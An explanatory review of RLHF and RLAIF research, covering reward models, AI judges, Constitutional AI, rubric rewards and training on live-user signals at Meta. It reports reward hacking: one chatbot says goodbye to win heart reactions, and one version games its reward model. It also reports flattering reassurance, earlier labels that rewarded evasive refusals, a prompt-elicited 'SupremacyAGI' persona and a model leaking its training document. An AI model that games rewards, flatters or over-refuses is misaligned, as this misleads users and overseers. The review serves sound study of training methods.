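A reward model that is wrong on nearly a third of pairs can still improve a language model's writing considerably, because mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out over many stories. People judged the final stories, which is much better evidence than a rise in the reward. But the researchers don't say who the judges were. If the judges were the screenwriters whose choices had trained the reward model, the test would have the weakness that Ziegler and colleagues warned of.

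Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to advise writers on their stories. They built three reward models from existing human ratings of 1,920 pieces of AI-written advice. One scored whether the advice identified the story's biggest problem (priority), another whether it was specific to the story, and the third whether following it would improve the story (actionability). The total reward was the average of the three scores.

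Three kinds of judge assessed the advice, and they sometimes disagreed. The first was the reward models, whose scores rose for every model trained, as expected. The second, a panel of three AI judges, usually preferred the trained versions too. But for a Llama model given a short, open prompt, the panel ranked the trained version's advice lower on all three story collections, even though the reward rose on all three.

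The third group consisted of five people with experience of writing or editing, who rated 600 pieces of advice from 1 to 5 on the same three criteria and on overall constructiveness. For Google's Gemma 2, averaged over the collections, their ratings compare with the reward scores (from 0 to 1) as follows:

| Training | Priority, reward score | Priority, people | Actionability, reward score | Actionability, people | Constructiveness, people |
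|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 4.23 | 0.76 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| All three rewards | 0.87 | 4.24 | 0.86 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Actionability only | 0.83 | 4.45 | 0.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Training with all three rewards raised the priority score by 0.20, but people saw practically no change in priority. Constructiveness did improve, but only slightly. Training on actionability alone led to larger gains, even in priority as people judged it. This is possibly because the priority reward model was the least accurate of the three, so training to raise its score may have taught the model little that readers notice.

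The five people agreed only modestly, with a coefficient of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rated only the advice. Stahl and colleagues did not have writers revise their stories, so whether the advice leads to better fiction remains untested.

### What a win rate measures

A win rate measures quality only if the opponent is a sensible choice and the judge looks for the right things. InstructGPT won 85%, 71% or 73% of the time, depending on its opponent. Summaries that copied the first three sentences of a Reddit post beat human-written ones 97% of the time, though few people would call copying the better way to write a summary.

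A comparison doesn't record how strong the preference was, so a tiny difference can produce a high win rate. If two condolence notes were identical except for a spelling mistake in one, almost every reader would choose the correct one, giving it a win rate close to 100%. Ratings, such as the share of top marks that Stiennon and colleagues reported, give some idea of how good the winner is.

Ziegler and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters, which makes a lead look larger than counting each vote separately. If each rater independently picked the trained model 78% of the time, the majority would pick it 88% of the time.

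A model trained on raters' judgements also learns the side effects of the instructions those raters follow. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, their model, InstructGPT, replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that the instruction partly caused this hedging. A rater following it may well prefer that reply, but a reader who just wanted an answer wouldn't.

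Most importantly, a win rate measures first-reading judgements by people who didn't ask for the text. InstructGPT's raters often couldn't tell why a customer wanted a response. A rater comparing condolence notes isn't the bereaved colleague, who may have received three similar notes that week. None of these experiments tested whether readers still liked the text later, or after reading twenty more from the same model, so the smiling policeman could win every comparison and still spoil a novel. Hiring new raters, as Ouyang and colleagues did, guards against learning the tastes of particular people, but the new raters didn't ask for the text either.

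### Would a thousand good examples do?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) questioned whether developers need all these comparisons. Their model, also called LIMA, was Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its responses with other models' responses to 300 prompts, and could declare a tie. LIMA won or tied 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4, which won outright the other 57% of the time.

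Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, later training should need only a few examples. The 2019 experiment fits this view, since 5,000 choices were enough to make a model cheerful. But style is less superficial in a condolence note than in an answer about chemistry, because it is most of what the user wants from the note.

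The comparison between LIMA and DaVinci003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models also differed in their pretraining. None of the five models compared with LIMA was the same LLaMA model trained on human comparisons.

LIMA also relied on human preferences, but through the selection of training examples instead of a reward model. Most of its examples came from websites where readers vote or editors moderate. The Stack Exchange answers were the top-voted ones, and the researchers picked 150 stories and poems by hand from the most upvoted on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts. In a test with a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, although the grader was another language model.

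Later research supports part of the hypothesis. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), comparisons of pretrained models with their chat versions suggest that much of the difference lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, which a short prompt or well-chosen data can also change. But the paper argues that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

Preference training can improve on SFT, even though SFT alone can teach a style cheaply. Two of the experiments above each compared an SFT model with a version of the same base model that had further training. InstructGPT beat its SFT version, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts, in 73% of comparisons. Alibaba's SFT model, trained on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, lost to the version with further reinforcement learning by 72.4% to 17.5%. Developers in 2026, including Amazon, still combine the two methods.

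Neither experiment chose its examples as carefully as LIMA did, or spent as much on good examples as on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test training on an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries, but they couldn't afford to because their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of raters' time.

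## Can an AI judge stand in for a human one?

An AI judge can compare two condolence notes in seconds for a few cents. RLAIF trains language models on such judgments. In the terms of the 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it replaces the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that an AI judge does. Whether this works depends on how closely the two probabilities match, and on what the policy learns where they differ.

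### From a question to a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 models as judges. With the condolence notes, their procedure would go as follows:

1. The developer writes a prompt containing the criterion (say, "Which note would comfort the recipient more?"), the user's request and the two notes, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends with "Preferred Response=".
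2. The program reads off the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescales them to add up to 1.
3. The program swaps the two notes and asks again, because the order can affect the answer.
4. It averages the two results for each note.
5. The developer trains a reward model on these averages, then trains the policy against the reward model.

Suppose the judge gives the warm note 0.80 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The average is 0.625. A single human comparison records only a winner, but this label also has a strength. The reward model's loss becomes

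loss = −[0.625 × log p + 0.375 × log(1 − p)]

where p is the reward model's own predicted chance that the warm note wins. The loss is lowest at p = 0.625, which corresponds to a gap of 0.51 between the two scores. It would be a mistake to read the label as a forecast that 62.5% of readers will choose the warm note. It expresses how sure one model is of its answer.

The swap in step 3 matters most with small judges. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of pairs. The smallest did so in 56%. In those cases the largest nearly always chose the first summary and the smallest nearly always chose the second. Averaging the scores from both orders cancels this bias, but the resulting label may carry no information about which text is better. For example, if a judge gives 0.9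 to whichever note comes first, both notes average 0.5.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, which they call direct RLAIF. During training, the judge rates each of the policy's responses from 1 to 10. The program again uses the probability of each rating instead of only the most likely one, so the score is a weighted average. If the judge gives a note a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, the score is 7.1. The program then rescales the score to between −1 and 1, which gives a reward of about 0.36.

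A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's writing moves away from the responses it was trained on. Direct RLAIF avoids this because its judge doesn't depend on those responses, but the judge has to run on every response throughout training. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge labels the comparisons only once, so a developer can use a much larger judge.

Rating responses is also a different task from comparing them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that annotators' ratings of two responses disagreed with their ranking of the same two in 60% of cases, for both human and AI annotators. Switching from comparisons to ratings may therefore change which responses the training rewards.

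### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues trained matching pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on existing human comparisons and the other on AI labels. Each policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model, and the judge was the largest. People then ranked the models' responses to prompts that neither model had seen in training. The figures in brackets are estimates for responses of equal length.

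| Comparison | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the SFT model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF against the SFT model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Readers had no clear preference between the outputs of the two kinds of training. On a third task, which used prompts likely to draw harmful replies, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model.

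More than half of the RLAIF and RLHF models' lead over the SFT model in summarisation came from length. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, the RLHF ones 161 and the SFT ones 132. Training on human labels lengthened the summaries about as much as training on AI labels did, although an AI judge may well be biased toward longer text.

The judge agreed with human raters on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful-dialogue pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs, using the best prompt for each task. Lee and colleagues compare the first figure with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in Stiennon and colleagues' summary data, and conclude that the judge does well. The comparison slightly overstates the judge's performance because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, which are presumably the easy ones.

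The judge's size affected its agreement with people more than the prompt did. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first usually raised agreement by about a percentage point. Worked examples mostly didn't help with summaries, and including eight of them lowered agreement from 77% to 70%. With the same prompt, the medium-sized PaLM 2 model agreed with people 74% of the time and the smallest 63%.

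Even the smallest judge was good enough to train with. A policy of the same size, trained on its labels, beat the SFT model in 68% of summary comparisons, or 59% after adjusting for length. Direct RLAIF with the same judge did better still, and readers preferred its summaries to those from ordinary same-size RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The experiment can't show whether the gain came from avoiding a stale reward model or from having the judge rate summaries instead of comparing them, since both changed at once.

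A reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how much readers liked the resulting policy. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, by 5 points on summaries and 8 on helpful dialogue, yet readers liked the resulting policies equally. In another test, Lee and colleagues compared a short prompt for the judge with a detailed one that asked for reasoning. The short prompt led to a more accurate reward model (78% against 74%), but in the one pair of policies compared, readers preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

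Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences, while the RLHF summaries sometimes included invented but plausible details, such as the age of the person who wrote the post. Several RLAIF summaries ended "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. Raters compared 70 pairs of summaries on accuracy, coverage and coherence. The difference between the two methods wasn't significant, but only a large difference would be detectable with so few pairs.

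At 2023 prices for GPT-4, an AI label cost an estimated $0.06 or so, including a second reading in reversed order. A human label from Google's annotation service, which charged by the word, cost about $0.67. At those rates, labelling all 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. These estimates leave out the cost of training the annotators and setting up the AI judge.

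### Was the judge simply a better writer?

In most RLAIF experiments, the judge is a much stronger model than the one being trained. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* whether a developer would do better to train the weaker model to imitate responses written by the stronger one.

At the time, many openly available models were trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's responses, then with RLAIF using the stronger GPT-4 as judge. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with several pretrained models and one fixed set of user prompts. They used 10% of the prompts for SFT, since more had barely helped, and the rest for DPO on GPT-4's comparisons. Compared with SFT on GPT-3.5's responses, RLAIF raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for every model except the weakest, Llama 7B.

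Fine-tuning the same models on GPT-4's own responses to all the prompts, without any comparisons, matched or beat RLAIF every time. When GPT-4's responses were also used for the SFT stage of RLAIF, the comparisons added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude as both writer and judge. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from replacing GPT-3.5 with a better model.

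Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that even an excellent judge can't reward a response that the policy never writes. They illustrated this with 100 imaginary responses, ranked by quality. A teacher's responses clustered around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher produced better responses on average than learning from perfect comparisons of the student's own attempts.

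They don't extend the conclusion to human feedback. People find it much easier to choose between two notes than to write an excellent one, and hired writers have little incentive to try. For a language model, comparing may take more work than writing, because it means reading the prompt and two whole responses.

The experiment has weaknesses, though. The same model, GPT-4 or Claude, judged both the training responses and the final test. Sharma and colleagues reason that this should favour RLAIF, which had trained on that judge's preferences. But it could equally favour the imitators if GPT-4 gives higher ratings to writing that resembles its own, and no people compared the results. The comparisons used for training also came from a fixed set. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that DPO does far better with fresh responses, so RLAIF might have come out ahead if it had used them.

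Lee and colleagues' results show that AI feedback can work without a stronger judge. In their direct RLAIF experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The model could evidently recognise a better reply more reliably than it could produce one. This matters most to a company training the strongest model available, because there is no better writer for that model to imitate. If a small model writes stiff condolence notes, training it on a few thousand good ones from a larger model is probably cheaper than using AI feedback.

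### Constitutional AI

An AI judge needs criteria to judge by. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) set them out in 16 short written principles, called a constitution. The method, developed at Anthropic, introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and was meant to make an assistant harmless without any human labels for harm.

The first stage is critique and revision. An assistant already trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. A program then asks the same assistant to critique its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the wifi example, the rewritten answer advises the user not to do it. The program repeats this four times per prompt, drawing a new principle each time, and the developer fine-tunes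 a pretrained model on the revisions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and an AI judge chooses between them using another randomly drawn principle. One such principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's choices train a reward model, which is then used for reinforcement learning as usual.

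The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, but people still supplied its 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. The assistant that wrote the critiques had already gone through RLHF, and the researchers wrote the principles and some worked examples.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with the largest models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Written reasoning also caused a problem in the second stage. The judge's reasoning usually included its choice, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1, which was far too confident. Bai and colleagues restricted them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which stopped the policy from learning to write extreme responses.

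Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never dodged a question. Part of that advantage came from a change in the workers' instructions. The human labels dated from an earlier project in which workers simply picked the less harmful response, which rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection, which the earlier workers had not been asked to do.

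This is also an argument for written principles. Correcting the old labels would have meant collecting tens of thousands of new ones, while a principle takes a minute to rewrite. When some responses were preachy, Bai and colleagues reworded several principles to discourage accusatory answers, and thought the tone improved.

The researchers also found that with too much training, the assistant began adding reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Any one of these replies might pass for kindness, and an AI judge that compares two responses at a time can't detect that the assistant repeats the same reassurance across conversations.

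### From principles to a character

Developers use similar documents in character training, which gives a model a consistent manner. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a pretrained model has no default personality because it learned to continue text in the manner of whoever wrote it. Later training makes it respond as one character, usually a friendly and mild-mannered assistant, though it can slip out of that character. In February 2024, users found that a single leading question could get Microsoft's Copilot to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship.

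Constitutional AI's two stages would work for a trait such as "warm without gushing" as well as for harmlessness. The model could criticise a stiff condolence note as impersonal and rewrite it, and the judge could then compare new notes by the same standard.

Anthropic has moved toward longer descriptions. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* contrasts Anthropic's 2022 list of principles, from which the program drew one at a time, with a document that came to light in late 2025. Claude models had begun to mention a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. The document sets out who Claude should be and why. Anthropic confirmed that it had used supervised training on the document, so a model's character doesn't have to come from a judge's comparisons. The company has since published a new version of its constitution, which Understanding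 AI describes as an in-depth account of the personality Anthropic wants Claude to have.

### Scoring against a rubric

A principle such as "choose the kinder response" leaves the judge to decide what kindness involves. A rubric breaks that decision into smaller questions. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rubric-based rewards as a more recent use of AI judges that extends reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers.

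For the condolence note, a developer might write four criteria and give each a weight. The judge marks each one as met or not met, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met divided by the sum of all four weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Stiff note | Warm note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the father's death | 3 | yes | yes |
| Sounds like a person who knows the recipient | 3 | no | yes |
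| Offers specific help | 2 | no | yes |
| Would suit a colleague who hardly knows the sender | 2 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **0.8** |

The yes-or-no answers are easier to check than a bare preference, and a developer who disagrees with the result can see which criterion produced it. But the result depends on the weights. If the last criterion had a weight of 5, the notes would tie, and with any higher weight the stiff one would win. The result is therefore still a matter of taste, but the taste is now that of whoever chose the weights instead of the judge's.

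The second criterion is also nearly as vague as the original question, and the third is easy to satisfy without improving the note. A policy trained on this rubric could learn to offer dinner in every note. A developer can instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score, rather than adding up separate answers. The score can then reflect that an offer is out of place, but it is harder to explain.

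### Turning an expert's critiques into a rubric

Someone has to write the rubric, and people who judge writing well can't always say what they are looking for. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to get the criteria from an expert's critiques of particular stories. They cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) by Gunjal and colleagues as one of the earlier methods that use written rubrics to improve an AI judge's scores.

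Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write 1,000-word short stories, which a second copy of the model graded. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, served as the "expert", standing in for a person with limited time. It wrote a detailed assessment of each story before scoring it out of 100. Training directly on these scores raised the stories' expert scores by 39 points, but took on the order of 100,000 gradings, far more than a human expert could supply. The experiment measured how much of that gain training with the Qwen3-8B grader could achieve.

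To make a rubric, they showed Opus 4.1 ten stories with its own assessments and the weak grader's, and asked it to write guidance for the weak grader. They generated 20 such rubrics, kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's, and averaged those scores. Every 50 training steps, they had the expert check 100 stories. If the expert's scores had fallen, they stopped, collected new critiques and wrote new rubrics.

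| How the weak grader learned | Share of the 39 points gained | Expert gradings needed |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's instructions only | 8% | – |
| Rubrics written from critiques | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, smaller sets | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, largest set | 100% | 3 times fewer |

The rubrics raised the gain from about 3 points to 14, and nearly all of it came in the first round. After that, the policy had learned to satisfy the grader, and new rubrics didn't help much. Fine-tuning the grader on the critiques worked far better, which suggests that the written criteria left out much of the expert's judgement.

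The critiques were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the largest set, the policy was exploiting the grader's mistakes within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both with the same amount of data. A human editor could therefore write comments without scores, which most editors would probably prefer.

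In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, rubrics did no better than the expert's instructions alone. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable graders may need less explicit guidance.

These gains are in the scores Opus 4.1 gave the stories, and no human readers took part. The scores were also rather noisy, typically varying by 4 or 5 points for the same story. Even training directly on them eventually led to mode collapse, in which a model produces much the same text repeatedly, and the researchers had to choose by hand where to stop. Reaching "100%" means matching an AI judge at that stopping point. With only one or two runs per method, small differences between methods are unreliable.

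### Fiction is harder to judge

AI judges agree with people less often about stories than about summaries. In Alibaba's test, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched screenwriters' choices only about 60% of the time. Fein and colleagues' best untrained judge did no better than chance on AI-written stories, the kind of text it would have to judge when used to train a model. Newer models may do better.

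How much an AI judge's errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose 80% of readers prefer the warm note, and an AI judge imitates a randomly chosen reader but reverses that reader's preference one time in five, at random. The warm note then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the comparisons. The gap between the notes' scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but the warm note stays ahead, and a weaker KL penalty can make up for the smaller gap. Random errors mostly increase the number of labels needed.

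A judge that prefers longer notes, or notes in its own style, makes the same error every time, so more labels won't correct it. Developers can deal with position bias by swapping the order of the notes, and with length bias by balancing length in the data or adjusting for it afterwards. Self-preference is harder to remove because there is no simple feature to swap or count. Developers can at least use a judge from a different model family than the policy and have people do the final evaluation. But a judge from another family may share this bias, since Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models generally favor machine-written stories.

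One compromise is to combine many cheap AI labels with a smaller number of human ones. When Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both, the resulting policy did no better than with human labels alone. It won 71% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. But they had human labels for the whole dataset, so the AI labels could add little. The statistical review describes 2026 work on the more realistic case, where human labels are scarce and are used to correct the bias in the AI ones. For fiction, human labels are probably most useful for pairs where both stories came from the model in training, because the AI judge was no help with those.

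## How is feedback from live users turned into a training signal?

"Live feedback" can mean either that a developer pays raters to judge the newest version of a model while training continues, or that it collects signals from people using a finished product. These users know what they wanted. For example, a woman who asks for a condolence note to a colleague knows him, while a paid rater can only guess what he is like. But nobody pays her to judge the note, and she will most likely copy it and leave without commenting on it.

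### Paid raters and weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and ask for help with any text task they liked. At each turn, the workers saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. For about five weeks, the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy roughly once a week, then gave the workers the new policy to talk to. This added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 on helpfulness they had collected with earlier models.

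New comparisons were meant to correct the reward model where it had little evidence, as in the 2017 robot and Atari experiments. Here that meant choices between two good responses, which are also harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of the workers' choices between responses from the original model, but only 67% between responses from the weekly models.

To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, Bai and colleagues ran training twice, with about 44,000 comparisons each time. The first run used only comparisons from the original model. The second used equal shares from the original model, best-of-n selection and the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second run. Because best-of-n responses made up a third of that run's data, the test is stronger evidence for comparing better responses than for updating the model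 weekly.

The feedback was recent, but when the researchers first reviewed their workforce, about 20 workers had supplied some 80% of the data. The researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Anthropic paid the workers to ask for help, so the answers rarely affected them.

### What users do, and what it may mean

Product users seldom compare two responses for the developer. They leave traces of behaviour instead, and most traces have more than one reading.

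| Signal | It may mean | It may also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | The user liked the response | The user is cheerful, or is saying goodbye |
| Thumbs-down | The response was bad | The response was right but unwelcome |
| Another message soon afterwards | The user is enjoying the conversation | The response missed the point and the user is trying again |
| Request for a change | The response fell short in the way described | The user has had a new idea |
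| Asking for a new version | The first version was poor | The user is curious what else will come up |
| Keeping the text | The text was good enough to use | The user was in a hurry |
| Returning the next day | The product is useful | The user has formed a habit |
| Mouse and eye movements | A passage interested the user | A passage confused the user |

Meta has considered most of these signals for its chatbots. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses what happens to the text after the model generates it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) proposes using mouse and eye movements as signals.

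Politeness makes what users say less reliable as feedback. A user who has given up on a note may still type "thanks, that's great". *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users, points out that politeness doesn't distort actions in this way. For example, a shop customer who gives up politely still doesn't buy anything.

### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a Meta model on heart reactions, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a response by holding a finger on it.

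The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with users staying. Users whose ratio of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. For someone with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds would raise that chance to 51.9%. This is only a correlation, since people who like the chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

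Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of responses. A classifier that always predicted "no heart" would therefore be right 99.9% of the time but give the policy no training signal. To avoid this, Han and colleagues built a training set of a million conversations, 10% of which had a heart. Collecting those 100,000 conversations takes about 100 million responses at the usual rate.

They then trained a classifier, built like a reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to predict p, the probability of a heart. The classifier reads up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the response. Its loss is −log p if the response got a heart and −log(1 − p) if it didn't. Overrepresenting hearts inflates the predictions, so a predicted chance of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This inflation doesn't affect training, which depends on how the responses rank, because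 it doesn't change their order.

An ordinary reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, but the heart classifier is trained on only one response per conversation, so it may attribute a heart to the response when it came from the user's good mood. To measure the effect, the researchers took a public set of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, randomly discarded one response from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A classifier trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the winner of a pair than an ordinary reward model. This result is encouraging, but the raters who produced those labels had looked at both responses, while a user who sends a heart has seen only one.

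On new conversations, the classifier scored responses with a heart higher than those without one 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people send hearts. Hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and companionable chat, and often came at the end of a conversation.

Han and colleagues also used the classifier to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users sent hearts when they tried those versions. The company could therefore use the classifier to identify, before release, a version that users would like less, at least by this measure. The classifier was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give justified refusals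 lower scores, because users rarely send hearts after a refusal.

### What the hearts changed

The team trained the policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the heart classifier and two reward models built on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each scored responses to its own set of prompts. The policy generated four responses to a prompt, and training updated it toward the one that scored best, with a KL penalty. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts varied. Meta then assigned users at random to one of three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

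| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 28% (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), which is only 280 more hearts per million prompts. The moderate version raised it by 9.7%, with an interval of about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and many hearts.

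Han and colleagues report a 16% loss of helpfulness for the aggressive version. Only differences between these scores are meaningful, so the 0.25-point drop is more informative than the percentage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 0.25 lower should win about 44% of comparisons. The moderate version's drop of 0.07 corresponds to a win rate of about 48%.

The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In one sample, the baseline wished a grateful user a good rest of the day, while the trained model wished them a blessed day full of joy, love and positivity.

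The trained models also said goodbye too often. In the training data, responses containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the classifier learned to score them highly. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The extra goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, but they can't explain most of the rise in hearts. Even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. The warmer tone is a likelier cause, and some users evidently liked it.

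To address this, the team kept the weight on hearts low. For later work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would discourage the model from saying goodbye at the beginning of a conversation while still allowing it at the end.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project at Meta. The company lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions of the model behind these characters. It tested the first seven mostly in-house and released the other eight to the public.

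The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured in two ways during week-long tests with randomly assigned users. Breadth is the share of periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over all users. Depth is the total engagement per user, counting only users who engaged at least once. Suppose that, over seven days, one user chats every day and sends 70 messages, another chats on one day and sends 10, and a third never opens the app. If engagement is counted in messages and the periods are days, breadth is (7/7 + 1/7 + 0)/3, or 0.38, and depth is 80/2, or 40. If the second user had sent no messages either, depth would rise to 70 even though total engagement had fallen, while breadth would drop to 0.33.

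Training can't use these numbers directly, so the team needed a reward that could stand in for them. For each version it went through the same cycle:

1. It sampled recent conversations from the product after filtering them for safety and privacy. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample, so that a few popular ones wouldn't dominate.
2. Trained annotators compared pairs of responses and chose the more engaging one.
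3. The team fitted Bradley-Terry reward models to these choices.
4. It trained the next version with SFT on high-scoring responses, then a little DPO, then reinforcement learning against the reward model.
5. It tested the result on live users.

So the main reward still came from paid people. Users contributed the conversations and, through the live tests, the final verdict.

Seven of the eight public versions raised engagement. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, and the largest in depth was 19.4%. Some of the improvement came from images the team added rather than from better writing. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting the model send them unprompted contributed to a further 2.1%.

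The project gives good evidence that feedback becomes less useful with age. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 56% of annotators' choices in a batch from that November, and 50% of those made while chatting with a character. Adding the November batch to its training data raised these figures to 73% and 63%. In a separate live test, the team trained two copies of one checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version of the model and the other on conversations with older versions. The copy trained on the newer conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

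### Version 12

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public product, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. With real users, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had begun producing responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep the win rate on user conversations below 65%, ideally around 60%. If a new version beats its predecessor by a wide margin according to the reward model, it has probably learned to raise its scores in ways that people don't prefer. The exact ceiling is based largely on one failure, so it isn't a reliable guide for other developers.

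Emojis had also become much more frequent in versions 11 and 12, but they can't be the whole explanation, because version 11 was one of the most successful, with an 18.2% gain in depth. The reward was only one source of the emojis. In one experiment, the researchers removed every emoji before the reward model scored a response, and the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so the team began cleaning up the prompts as well.

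### Why Meta kept user signals out of the main reward

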